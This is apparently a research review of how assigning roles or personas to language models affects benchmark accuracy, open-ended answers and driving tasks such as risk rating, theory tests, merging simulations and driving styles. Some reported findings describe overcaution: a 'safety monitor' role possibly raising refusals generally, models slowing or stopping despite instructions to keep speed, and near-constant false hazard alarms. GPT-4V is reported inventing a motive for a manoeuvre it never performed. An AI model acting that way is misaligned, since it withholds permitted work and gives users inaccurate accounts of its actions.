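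The 44-point gain came from Gemma 3 12B on AQuA, where accuracy rose from 23.2% to 67.3% with the role. The baseline was barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, yet the same model solved more than 85% of a set of school arithmetic problems without a role. Software marked the answers by searching each reply for a letter, so the role may have helped the model state its choice in a form the software could read. On OpenBookQA, a set of common-sense science questions, this model's score fell from 85.4% to 51.4% with the role.

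Khan and colleagues also tested six models with a role but without the step-by-step instruction, again using the best role and position for each. All six improved on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. GPT-4o mini rose from 67.3% to 79.9% on AQuA, a gain of about 32 correct answers that is unlikely to be due to chance. But four of the six models got worse on OpenBookQA. The team ran no significance tests and did not include models trained to reason at length before answering.

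Changing "expert" to "amateur" lowered the score in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark tested. Deleting "expert" had a less consistent effect and made no difference in two combinations. A role can more easily make a model worse than better, perhaps because a model already answers as a capable assistant by default.

Another source of gains is information contained in the role. In the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the clearest improvements came when a language model read each question and wrote a matching expert role. With moderately specialised roles, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. The most specialised roles included an expert in "properties of the ceiling function", which rounds numbers up, so the role revealed the question's topic. A hint such as "This question concerns the ceiling function" might have helped just as much, but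 the team did not test the hint without the role.

The age of the models explains only some of the disagreement. GPT-3.5 gained most on tasks where it did not reason step by step unprompted, and newer models need less prompting to do so. But Khan and colleagues report gains on GPT-4.1, while Zheng and colleagues found none on several models from 2024. Hu and colleagues tested two small models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and found that almost any persona raised scores in reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the question. The extra text seems to have helped these models more than the expertise it described.

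### What a role does for open-ended answers

The case for roles is stronger when a task has no single correct answer. "Explain this as a driving instructor" implies patience, plain words, a sensible order and attention to common mistakes. A user could ask for each of these separately, but might not think of them all.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such requests on eight models in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took real conversations in which users had assigned a role and wrote two versions of each task, identical except that one left out the role. An AI judge scored the answers to both versions against the same checklist. The table shows how much the role changed the scores of five of the models, in percentage points of each scale.

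| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Strict instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |

The gains in depth and completeness remained after the team adjusted for answer length. Three people who scored 100 pairs of answers agreed with the AI judge about as well as they agreed with each other. In one example, a user asked for a way to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Adding the words "as a data scientist" changed the content of the answer as well as its tone. The answer with the role covered how to handle rare cases in the data and warned that the usual fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, showed no gain in depth or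 completeness.

Every model became worse at following exact instructions, such as writing eight sentences or ending with a set phrase, when given an expert role. A computer program checked this, so the result didn't depend on an AI judge's preferences. This would matter for a driving system that needs the single word "brake" and gets a paragraph of advice. Role-based answers also tended to include more unsupported details, mostly because they were longer. In the largest Qwen model, 7.3% of role-based answers failed the check for such details, most often because of invented or unsupported statistics. The effect on factual correctness was positive or negative depending on which AI judge scored the answers, so this study doesn't show whether an expert role made the models more accurate.

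A single quality score can hide these trade-offs. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions without a role and with roles chosen in three ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The best method of choosing a role raised depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy (4.05 to 4.01) and the overall average (4.39 to 4.38) hardly changed.

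The team wrote its role prompts to encourage professional terminology, which itself made answers somewhat less clear. Roles helped slightly when people wanted advice, especially about health and psychology. For requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, answers scored 4.44 without a role and 4.32 with one.

Naming the intended reader in a prompt may suit an answer to that reader better than giving the model a role. Zheng and colleagues found that "You are talking to a" followed by a role gave slightly more accurate answers than "You are a" followed by the same role, which suggests that a user can specify an audience without losing accuracy.

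Hu and colleagues claim that expert roles bring answers closer to human preferences, but their evidence is mixed. An AI judge, not people, scored the conversations on a ten-point scale. With matching expert roles, the average score rose from 7.23 to 7.46 for Llama-3.1-8B, barely changed for Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 8.74 to 7.16 for Mistral-7B. The safety results were more consistent, with a "safety monitor" role making all three models refuse harmful requests more often. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average refusal rate rose from 60.3% to 67.3%. These rates cover only harmful requests, so the role may have made the models more likely to refuse any request.

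## How well does a model judge traffic scenes from the driver's seat?

Models tested between 2023 and 2025 ranked road scenes by risk much as people do, but they often misread lights, missed signs and misjudged how their own car was moving. An exam question states its facts in words, whereas with a road picture a model has to find the traffic light and read its colour before it can apply traffic law.

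### Five drives, one frame at a time

Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4V the role of an experienced driver in five filmed drives: leaving a car park, turning left at a busy crossroads, turning round at a highway ramp, leaving a main road and making a U-turn. They took frames from each film at regular intervals and sent them to GPT-4V one by one. They also gave it the driver's goal and details such as the car's speed. For each frame, GPT-4V returned an observation and an action.

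Its actions were mostly cautious. In the car park, where it was unclear what a pedestrian and a distant car would do next, GPT-4V chose to keep to a low speed and prepare to stop. Traffic lights gave it more trouble. At the crossroads, where the goal was to turn left, it answered as follows:

| Frame | What GPT-4V reported | Action it proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green light | Turn left if it is safe |
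| 2 | No light visible, cars ahead braking | Stay in position |
| 3 | Red for left turns, green for straight on | Drive straight on |
| 4 | Green, but only for traffic going straight on | Turn left cautiously |

GPT-4V misread the lights in frames 3 and 4. In frame 3, the mistake led it to abandon the turn the prompt required. In frame 4, it reported that the green light did not apply to left turns, then recommended turning left "cautiously" anyway. Even a cautious turn would have broken the rule it had just described.

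During the U-turn, GPT-4V mistook the traffic lights on a side road for its own and decided to stay stopped. In its response to the next frame, it noted that the car seemed to be moving, "which should not be the case since the traffic signal is red". The car was moving because the frames came from recorded video, not a closed-loop test in which GPT-4V's decisions controlled the car. Stopping needlessly or too late therefore could not delay traffic or cause a crash.

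Wen and colleagues picked the scenes and graded the answers themselves, a method they acknowledge is "somewhat less stringent" than a formal test. They didn't test GPT-4V without the role of a seasoned driver, and it might have been just as cautious without that role.

In *GPT-4V Explorations*, Li (2024) repeated this qualitative exercise with vehicles at mining sites, where many roads have no lane markings. The five tasks were a U-turn, overtaking, finding the way out of the site, parking and merging. GPT-4V handled the overtaking well, but it took a wrong turn on the way out and, while merging, described its own moving vehicle as stationary.

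### Reasons for things that did not happen

Wen and colleagues used the driving-recorder prompt described earlier, which asks the model what it did as the driver and why, with a clip in which the car changes lanes to overtake a scooter. GPT-4V wrote that the scooter had crossed its lane, and that it had slowed down and steered "to avoid a potential collision with the scooter rider". The model had misread the scooter's path, described overtaking as giving way, and supplied a motive for giving way.

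The first mistake may come from the images. When a car pulls out to pass a scooter, the scooter shifts sideways in the image, much as it would if it were crossing in front of a car that kept to its lane. Li found a similar error in a clip from a parked vehicle. GPT-4V described its own vehicle as moving slowly, when only the other vehicles were moving.

GPT-4V could not have learned the motive from any picture. It had no memory of the drive and no record of the brakes or steering, but the question was worded as if it had acted and had reasons. Its answer fits the role-play account of Shanahan and colleagues, in which a model writes what its character would plausibly say. Playing a "mature driver" who comes across an aeroplane on a highway, GPT-4V even wrote that it was "grateful for the training and experience" that had prepared it for such surprises.

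The model might have misread the scooter's path even without the role, if it had been asked a neutral question such as "How did the car carrying this camera move?" It probably wouldn't have given the driver a motive, though, because that question doesn't ask for one. Checking the car's speed and steering records would show what the driver did and rule out any explanation that conflicts with them.

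### Rating risk like a crowd of drivers

Models do better when asked to compare scenes. *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test* (Driessen, Dodou and colleagues, 2024) used 210 photographs taken from a car on German roads. In an earlier study, 1,378 online participants had each rated 100 of these photographs, so each photograph had about 650 ratings. The participants were also asked to answer as drivers: "As a driver, how risky would you judge this situation".

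Driessen and colleagues used the correlation coefficient r to measure how closely GPT-4V's average ratings followed the human averages. An r of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect proportion, and an r of 0 means they have no linear relation.

When GPT-4V saw one photograph at a time, it rated the risk at 20 out of 100 in 73.7% of its answers. Even with 211 ratings per photograph, r was only 0.38. The researchers then sent four random photographs at a time and rescaled each set of four scores to the same average and spread. With about 19 ratings per photograph, r rose to 0.70, apparently because GPT-4V needed other scenes for comparison.

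They also asked 24 questions on topics such as stress, difficulty, comfort and obstacles, and combined the answers into one score, which raised r to 0.78. The study's best-known figure, 0.83, comes from a formula that also used the number of people in the picture, the size of the objects that a detection program found, and the car's speed. Those three measurements alone gave 0.75, without GPT-4V.

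Averaging helps because each rating contains some random error, and random errors tend to cancel out. Let r₁ be the correlation of a single set of ratings with the human averages, and let ρ be the correlation between one set of the model's ratings and another. If the sets are equally good, the average of k sets has the correlation

r_k = r₁ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

If r₁ and ρ are both 0.50, averaging four sets raises the correlation to 0.63, and averaging sixteen raises it to 0.69. Adding more sets can never raise it above 0.71, because averaging does not cancel errors that every set shares, such as always overlooking level crossings.

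Asking different questions can remove some of these shared errors, since the model is unlikely to make exactly the same errors on a question about stress as on one about collisions. Psychologists likewise measure a trait such as extraversion with many questionnaire items instead of one.

In the first round of the study, GPT-4V ranked or rated ten photographs at once, and all four prompts gave it the role of a driver. Only three of the 24 questions in the second round did so explicitly, and two of those were identical. The table shows some of the results, without minus signs, since high confidence goes with low risk.

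| What the question asked for | Driver role stated? | Correlation with human risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's driving skills here | No | 0.76 |
| Stress | Yes | 0.73 |
| Difficulty of the driving situation | No | 0.73 |
| Risk | Yes | 0.70 |
| Risk, as it appears in dashcam footage | No | 0.67 |
| Traffic density | No | 0.42 |
| Risk to pedestrians | No | 0.13 |

The two risk questions come closest to testing the role. They differ by only 0.03, which could easily be chance, and their wording differs in more than the role. The subject of the question mattered far more. Questions about how it would feel to drive through the scene matched the human ratings better than questions about the traffic or the road surface, even when they didn't mention a role. A phrase like "how confident would you feel about your driving skills" already implies that the model is the driver.

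If GPT-4V had rated every scene 30 points higher, its correlation with the human ratings would be the same. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the model would brake at the right time, because it doesn't measure the response criterion, the level of risk at which the model would brake. The human ratings measure how risky a scene looks to people, which may differ from how often crashes happen there.

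### Blind corners and stop signs

In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models*, Yoshihara, Jiang and colleagues (2025) aimed to automate part of the feedback that elderly drivers receive. They took 200 images from elderly drivers' dashcams, mostly on rural roads, and asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to judge how heavy the traffic was (four levels), how well the driver could see into the intersection (three levels) and whether a stop sign faced the car.

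Two experienced drivers labelled the same images. The researchers told them to judge each scene as if they were driving, which matched the viewpoint in the model's prompts. The researchers ran each of three prompt versions ten times per image. The zero-shot version contained a role, the task and the answer format. The few-shot version also explained one or two of the categories, and the fullest version explained all of them.

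| Judgement | Zero-shot | Some categories explained | All categories explained | The two people with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | 53.5% | 67.6% | 67.1% | 81.5% |
| Intersection visibility | 21.7% | 34.6% | 57.0% | 56.5% |
| Stop sign | 86.5% | 89.4% | 90.1% | 98.0% |

The first three columns of figures show how often GPT-4o agreed with the human labels. The last column is calculated from the number of images on which the two people disagreed: 37 for traffic, 87 for visibility and 4 for stop signs.

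GPT-4o's 21.7% agreement was worse than the roughly 33% expected from picking one of the three visibility levels at random. A model that got nothing useful from the images should do about as well as chance, so GPT-4o was probably defining "highest", "moderate" and "lowest" differently from the two drivers, and the explanations brought its definitions closer to theirs. With every category explained, it agreed with the two drivers about as often as they agreed with each other.

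The three versions differed only in how many categories they explained, so this improvement is good evidence that definitions help. The experiment doesn't test the effect of the role.

More explanation in the prompt didn't always help. With the few-shot prompt, GPT-4o correctly ignored vehicles in one image that were on a parallel road behind a fence, but with the fullest prompt, it overlooked the fence in a similar scene and gave a higher traffic level.

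The overall percentages also obscure the most dangerous mistakes, which are missed stop signs. With the fullest prompt, GPT-4o found only 55% of the stop signs, while correctly reporting no sign in 97% of the scenes without one. Its overall accuracy was 90.1%. These figures imply that about one scene in six had a stop sign, so GPT-4o did modestly better than a program that always answered "no stop sign", which would have been right about 84% of the time.

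GPT-4o's results for traffic were similar. It recognised 91% of the scenes with the lightest traffic, 47% at the next level, 29% at the level above that and none with the heaviest traffic. Few scenes had busier traffic, so these failures had little effect on the overall result.

Yoshihara and colleagues call GPT-4o's behaviour with stop signs "conservative", meaning that it reported a sign only when the evidence was strong. This is the wrong kind of caution for a driver. Repeating the question would not have helped much, because GPT-4o's answers varied between runs on only 9 of the 200 images and most of its mistakes were the same every time.

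The images were only 640 by 360 pixels, so a distant sign takes up very few pixels. A newer model or a sharper camera might pick up more of these signs. The study also had only two raters, both cautious drivers, and did not compare the labels with how the elderly drivers behaved.

### Taking the driving test

Learner drivers in the UK take a theory test in two parts. In the first, they must answer at least 43 of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly (86%). In the second, they watch video clips and respond as soon as they notice a developing hazard. In *Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models*, Pei, Wu and colleagues gave both parts to models from 2024 and early 2025.

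For the multiple-choice part, the researchers told the models to act as an "experienced driver" and reply with a single letter. GPT-4o answered 96.6% of 617 text questions correctly, but only 79.8% of 109 questions with pictures. The researchers averaged the two scores to get 88.2%, which was a pass. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93.4% and 77.1%, which averages to 85.2%, just below the pass mark.

This method gives the 109 picture questions as much weight as the 617 text ones. If every question counted equally, GPT-4o would score 94% and Claude 91%, and both would pass. If only the picture questions counted, every model would fail. Even in the role of an experienced driver, the models had more trouble reading the scene than knowing the rules. The study did not test them without the role, so its effect on either score is unknown.

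For the hazard test, Pei and colleagues cut 54 clips into frames 0.2 seconds apart. This time the assigned role was an AI that specialised in real-time visual analysis and hazard assessment. The prompt also gave examples of developing hazards, such as merging vehicles and crossing pedestrians. The two models tested had to answer 1 for a hazard or 0 for none.

| Model | Hazard frames flagged | Hazard frames missed | Safe frames flagged | Safe frames left alone |
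|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 270 | 2 | 1,139 | 84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 265 | 7 | 962 | 261 |

GPT-4o flagged 99% of the hazard frames, but also 93% of the safe ones. Only 19% of its alarms were correct, and a program that flagged every frame would have been correct 18% of the time. GPT-4o's response criterion was so low that its alarms gave a driver almost no information. In one example, it raised the alarm because a pedestrian on the pavement might have stepped into the road.

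GPT-4o's final score depended on how closely an alarm had to match the hazard in time. The match was the time that the alarm and the hazard overlapped, divided by the total time that either covered. When a 20% match was enough, GPT-4o got full marks. At 50%, a common threshold, it got half marks and failed, since learner drivers need 44 points out of 75, or 59%, to pass.

Pei and colleagues suggest that the models were too cautious because they had no special training on driving, because developers penalise models for underestimating risk, or because the prompt encouraged caution. They did not test these explanations separately. To measure how much the driver role contributed to the caution, they could run the same clips without the role but with the definition of a hazard, then compare missed hazards and false alarms.

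GPT-4o missed 45% of the stop signs in the Japanese study but flagged nearly everything in the British hazard clips. The images and prompts differed, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, they make it hard to call GPT-4o a cautious or careless driver in general. The amount of evidence it needed before reporting something depended heavily on what it was asked to report.

### Role sentences inside driving systems

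Developers often add an expert role to a driving system along with many other instructions, as Wu and Luo did in their "world-class expert" prompts for the RoboSense Challenge. Their first series of tests showed gains from image coordinates, driving rules and step-by-step reasoning, but did not measure the effect of the role separately.

Coordinates and rules help because a role contains no information about how the cameras are arranged. Wen and colleagues told GPT-4V that it was a "mature driver" and gave it shuffled pictures from around a car. They identified the front view and asked it to match the other pictures to the cameras. They reported that it matched every one incorrectly. Wu and Luo described the layout to their model, including which pixel positions belong to the left half of an image.

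In a second series of tests, they used damaged images and added more changes one at a time:

| Change | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| Choose earlier frames to suit the question | +1.36 |
| Stricter prompt for describing objects | +1.99 |
| Show an undamaged image for comparison | +0.07 |
| Consider alternative outcomes before answering | +9.26 |
| Adjust the randomness of answers for each task | +0.37 |
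| Move one prompt to the user message | +0.84 |

Together, these changes raised the average from 58.96 to 72.85. Two thirds of the gain came from telling the model to consider more than one outcome, such as another vehicle entering the car's path or staying out of it. Accuracy on multiple-choice prediction questions rose from 67.83% to 95.47% at that step. Again, no step tested the role separately.

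Even sensible instructions had mixed effects. In the first series, adding driving rules raised the score on multiple-choice questions from 64.15 to 75.47 but lowered the score for describing objects from 46.89 to 43.32. An expert role could also help with one type of question and hurt with another, and an average score for the whole system would not show the difference.

Other driving studies have varied the prompt without isolating the role. A simulator study, *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026), removed parts of the prompt one at a time and found that no single removal consistently made the models more like human drivers. In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025), prompting a model to look for early signs of danger barely changed its overall planning score. Fine-tuning the model on questions about potential risks raised the score from 67.13 to 71.09 with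 the same prompt. In one highway scene, the original model kept its speed behind a car with its brake lights on, while the fine-tuned model slowed down.

Specialised systems are also better at identifying exactly where the danger is. *DriveSafe*, by Artham, Gangisetty and colleagues, found that multimodal models given no worked examples did worse than specialised methods at this kind of detailed risk assessment.

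Newer models may be better at spotting objects. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) tested ten models on unusual traffic scenes and poor viewing conditions. The best, including Google's Gemini 3, found a larger share of the objects than a conventional detection program, by more than 25% in complex natural scenes. The paper did not test hazard perception, where a high detection rate can come with many false alarms, as it did for GPT-4o.

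## Does a model told to drive like a person behave like human drivers?

A model told to drive like a person behaves only partly like human drivers. In a simulated merging task, two models given this instruction followed some of the same patterns as people and missed others, and one of them crashed nine times as often. The instruction seems to have contributed little to the resemblance. Naming a driving style, such as "aggressive", also changes a model's speed much less than it changes a person's.

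### Two cars and one lane

The merging task is a closed loop, so a driver who brakes late may crash. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, first ran it with nine pairs of people. The two people in a pair could not see each other, and each watched a top-down view of two cars approaching a point where their lanes merged. Each person used pedals to control one car's speed but did not steer, and neither car had right of way. The researchers asked participants to keep their starting speed but avoid a collision. The steering wheel vibrated if they strayed from that speed, and they lost 20 seconds if they crashed.

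Both cars started in a tunnel, where participants could watch them but not control them. The 11 starting situations varied the cars' difference in speed, which was either zero or 0.8 metres per second, and their projected headway, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if both kept their speed. The projected headway was always less than a car's length, so the cars would collide unless someone sped up or slowed down. Each pair drove every situation ten times, which made 990 trials. Of these, 28 ended in a collision, leaving 962 in which one car went first.

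*General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, Delft University of Technology) gave the same 11 situations to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two 2025 models that reason before answering. Two separate copies of one model drove the two cars. The models received numbers and text but no images, so the study tests how they act as drivers, not how well they interpret images.

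Once per simulated second, the software sent each copy a new prompt with both cars' speeds, the distance between them and the distance to the merge point. The prompt also listed the last two seconds of movement and the model's previous plan. The model replied with M to merge first or Y to yield, a short explanation, and 20 acceleration values for the next four seconds. The simulator carried out the first five values, which covered the one second before the next prompt.

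The full prompt appears in the master's thesis behind the study, Mooi (2026), *Are base Large Language Models good human driver models?* The prompt gives the model a driver's viewpoint by telling it how fast "you are driving", and it sets a preferred speed, but it contains no sentence like "You are an experienced driver". It also lists four guidelines: avoid collisions, "try to make the behaviour human-like", keep an appropriate distance without taking needless risks, and keep reassessing the situation.

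Mooi had earlier tested a role sentence with a much simpler prompt and an older model, GPT-4.1. Collisions rose from 70% to 80% when the prompt told the model it was "a driver model that aims to emulate safe and realistic human driving behaviour", but the difference could be chance. Giving distances relative to the model's own car, instead of coordinates, cut collisions to 54.5%. Asking the model to decide whether to yield before it planned its speed cut them to 39.1%, although that addition also included the line about being human-like.

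### Who goes first

Mohammad and colleagues fitted the same formula to the people and to each model:

log-odds that the left car goes first = β₀ + β₁h + β₂Δv

Here h is the left car's projected headway in metres, and Δv is how much faster it starts, in metres per second. A positive coefficient means the left car is more likely to go first as that quantity rises.

| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
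|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of headway (β₁) | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| Effect of relative speed (β₂) | −3.30 | −0.57 (not significant) | +2.12 |
| Average gap at the merge point | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Typical departure from starting speed | 0.66 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| Trials in which both drivers changed speed substantially | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |
| Trials that ended in a collision | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |

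Both models used headway as people do, letting the car with the advantage go first, but neither reproduced the effect of relative speed. If both cars are due at the merge point at the same moment and the left one is 0.8 metres per second faster, then according to the fitted formulas, the left car goes first 5% of the time with human drivers, 50% with o3 and 86% with Gemini.

People have a sensible reason to let the slower car go first. If both cars are due at the merge point at the same moment, the faster car must be further from it when the drivers take control, so the slower car is already ahead. Siebinga and colleagues give a similar explanation for the human pattern. The estimate for o3 is uncertain, but its 95% range (about −1.5 to +0.4) is far from the human value.

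Mohammad and colleagues suggest that text may be a poor format for weighing position and speed together, but they don't rule out biases in the training data. Mooi adds that people judge movement by eye, whereas the models received exact distances and could calculate with them.

Gemini's average gap was almost identical to the human average, but the average gap leaves out collisions. Gemini had 28 collisions in 110 trials, while the human pairs had the same number in 990 trials. Comparing only the average gaps would make Gemini look like the better imitation of a human driver.

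o3 had the opposite problem. It never crashed, but it left gaps more than twice as long as people did, and both of its cars nearly always changed speed. This may be because both cars had the same model and the same prompt, so they tended to react alike. The absence of crashes is weaker evidence than it looks, since drivers with the human collision rate would get through 110 trials without a crash about 4% of the time.

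Mohammad and colleagues also scored the models on five human patterns: headway affects who goes first, relative speed affects who goes first, the gap grows with headway, the gap doesn't depend on relative speed, and drivers change speed in a few steady stretches instead of making constant small adjustments. Both models matched four of the five, missing only the effect of relative speed on who goes first, although one model never crashed and the other crashed in a quarter of its trials.

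The human data may not represent ordinary driving. Nobody in the simulator could get hurt, and the vibrating wheel discouraged people from changing speed, so they had reasons to accept smaller gaps than they would on a road. Mooi points out that drivers in real traffic accept gaps of about 10 metres at similar speeds, which is close to o3's average, so o3 may resemble those drivers more closely than it resembles the simulator participants.

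Researchers can also test for human-likeness by letting people share the road with the model. In *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026), people in one driving simulator met a left-turning car controlled from a second simulator behind a curtain. They didn't know whether a person or a system based on a language model was driving it. The study concluded that the system's behaviour was close to that of real drivers. This test helps show whether other drivers find a model's behaviour natural, but a model that seems natural at one junction could still be far more cautious than most people.

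### Removing the instruction to be human-like

Mohammad and colleagues ran seven ablations of the prompt. The scores in this table are the number of human patterns matched, out of five.

| Part removed | o3: collisions | o3: score | Gemini: collisions | Gemini: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 4 | 25.45% | 4 |
| Recent movements | 2.73% | 4 | 38.18% | 3 |
| Previous plan | 2.73% | 5 | 16.36% | 2 |
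| "Avoid collisions" | 3.64% | 4 | 30.91% | 4 |
| "Human-like" | 1.82% | 4 | 14.55% | 4 |
| "Keep an appropriate distance" | 0.91% | 4 | 26.36% | 4 |
| "Always reassess" | 0.91% | 3 | 27.27% | 4 |
| Deciding first whether to yield | 0.91% | 5 | 38.18% | 3 |

Without the instruction to be human-like, Gemini's collision rate fell from 25.45% to 14.55%, which was, if anything, closer to the human rate. Both models still matched four of the five human patterns, so they evidently didn't need the instruction for those. Perhaps the instruction made Gemini give less weight to avoiding collisions, but no experiment tested this.

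The samples are too small to show that the instruction caused any of Gemini's crashes. According to the study, the full prompt had 110 trials and each ablation had 55, which gives a 95% range for the change from a rise of about 2 percentage points to a fall of 23. The percentages published for this ablation fit 110 trials better than 55, but even then the range would start near zero. The table also compares the full prompt with other conditions 14 times, so one or two fairly large differences could easily arise by chance.

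Mooi came to a different conclusion about o3, calling the instruction vital because removing it lowered the model's score on seven criteria from three to two. The lost point was for letting each side go first about equally often when neither car had an advantage. Only about ten trials tested this, so the evidence is weak. He too found that Gemini had the fewest collisions without the instruction.

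In the last row of the table, where the researchers no longer asked for a decision on yielding first, o3 matched all five patterns, while Gemini crashed more often. A perfect score requires only that each effect be statistically reliable and in the right direction, so an effect can still be weaker than it is in humans. In Mooi's tables, o3's coefficient for relative speed under this prompt was −2.00, compared with −3.30 for humans.

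These ablations don't measure the effect of the driver role as a whole, because every prompt told the model that it was driving. There was no comparison prompt without the role, such as one asking the model to calculate suitable accelerations for a car.

### Asking for an aggressive or a cautious driver

People drive very differently when asked to adopt a style. In *PersonaDrive* (Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues, 2026), 15 people drove each of their routes three times in a simulator, under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions. They drove 79% faster when told to be aggressive than when told to be conservative.

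Srewa and colleagues then compared models that control a simulated car from a camera view. One was SimLingo, a vision-language model trained to drive, whose prompt named the driving style. Another was their own system, PersonaDrive, which builds on SimLingo but receives no style name. At each step, it searches recordings of people driving in the chosen style for the two moments most like the current scene and adds them to the prompt as examples.

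| Driver | Conservative | Neutral | Aggressive | Conservative to aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.4 m/s | 5.9 m/s | 7.8 m/s | +79% |
| SimLingo, given the style's name | 7.21 m/s | 7.37 m/s | 7.66 m/s | +6.2% |
| PersonaDrive, given human examples | 5.05 m/s | 5.52 m/s | 6.05 m/s | +19.8% |
| Drive My Way, trained for each style | 6.18 m/s | 6.34 m/s | 7.72 m/s | +24.9% |

Human examples changed the speed about three times as much as the style's name did. Part of that difference comes from fine-tuning, because Srewa and colleagues also trained PersonaDrive to use the examples. Drive My Way, an earlier system that learns each style through rewards, had a slightly wider range. PersonaDrive's aggressive driver was slower than SimLingo's conservative one, so a style label is a poor guide to a car's speed unless the model's usual speed is known.

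The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to SimLingo because the participants drove different routes and received instructions more specific than a style name. The conservative instruction included a target of 10–15 miles per hour on ordinary streets, and the aggressive one called for tailgating and cutting off merging vehicles. SimLingo might have changed its speed more if its prompt had included the same details.

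A driving style can also be simulated by changing what the driver perceives. In *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system called HDSim, in which a language model describes a driver and then works out how that driver would misperceive the road. An aggressive driver sees the cars ahead as further away than they are, and a drunk driver sees straight lane markings as curved. Software changes the overhead picture to match and passes it to a separate driving model, which is not assigned a role and drives as usual.

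To test the styles, the team asked five drivers to sort 3,901 recorded trajectories of real vehicles by apparent style, trained classifiers on the drivers' labels, and ran the classifiers on simulated trajectories. For comparison, they gave the same style descriptions to ProSim, a traffic simulator that follows written instructions. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and account for both missed cases and false alarms.

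| Style | HDSim, altered perception | ProSim, written description |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 97.8 | 86.5 |
| Cautious | 98.1 | 88.3 |
| Fatigued | 72.7 | 53.5 |
| Distracted | 45.0 | 0.0 |

Altering perception worked better for every style, and the gap was largest for distraction. This makes sense because distracted drivers miss things unintentionally. However, ProSim was designed for concrete instructions, not descriptions of character. The labels were also the five drivers' guesses based on how vehicles moved, so exaggerated aggressive driving might score better than a realistic version.

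Li and colleagues also report that traffic made up of such drivers exposed up to 68% more failures in self-driving systems than standard simulated traffic did. That makes HDSim useful for finding faults, but reckless traffic could expose faults without closely resembling human traffic.

### How models drive when nobody assigns a style

A style role changes a model's existing tendencies, and these differ between models. In *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Bao, Zhao and Li (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 text descriptions of driving situations without assigning a driving style. The four situations were merging onto a freeway, being merged in front of, following a cyclist and approaching a pedestrian crossing. Each had 1,500 variants, which differed in details such as weather, distances and how hurried the passenger was. They divided the variants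 among the three models and three languages, and the models chose an aggressive, neutral or conservative action.

Bao and colleagues analysed the choices with an ordered logit model, which assumes a hidden caution score behind each answer:

y* = αx + ε

In this equation, x stands for the details of the situation, α for their effects and ε for random variation. A score below the lower threshold produces the aggressive choice, a score above the upper threshold produces the conservative one, and a score between them produces the neutral one. The method assumes that each detail has the same effect at both thresholds. The data failed a test of this assumption, but the effects kept their direction and significance when the team dropped the assumption.

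Each figure here is the effect of changing one factor by one standard deviation. For yes-or-no factors such as rain, the full effect is about twice as large. In the freeway scenario, rain raised the probability of the conservative choice by 31 percentage points, and using GPT-4o instead of the other two models raised it by 28. A more urgent journey raised the probability of the aggressive choice by 19 points, writing the prompt in French instead of English raised it by 7, and writing it in Chinese by 6.

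The effect of language complicates using the model to simulate human drivers. French drivers may well differ from English-speaking ones, which Bao and colleagues mention as one possible explanation, but safety training mostly in English could produce the same result. The study did not compare the model's choices with those of real drivers in any country.

The models also varied too little in some situations. At the pedestrian crossing, GPT-4o and Llama chose to slow down and approach cautiously in every variant, and Llama never overtook the cyclist when prompted in English. Real drivers would surely not all do the same thing, so traffic simulated with one of these models would need another source of variety.

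Models can also drive more cautiously than instructed. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), researchers told small language models to put safety first, then efficiency and human-like behaviour, and to keep a high speed whenever it was safe. The models often slowed down or did nothing instead.

### Why researchers still want such drivers

Developers need simulated human drivers for the virtual traffic in which they test automated vehicles, but the usual models take work to set up. In a drift-diffusion model, for example, a driver waiting for a gap gathers uncertain evidence until it reaches a threshold. Researchers have to estimate that threshold and other quantities from data, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists as a difficulty.

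o3 matched four of five human patterns without any such fitting. This is the best argument for using general-purpose models, although some tuning did take place. Mooi tried ten versions of the prompt on GPT-4.1, compared each with the human data and combined the most useful parts. A developer who wants to use another model may have to repeat this work, as Gemini's crashes suggest.

Developers can also describe a different driver in seconds by replacing "cautious" with "aggressive" in the written instructions, but the SimLingo results show that the car may then drive almost as it did before.

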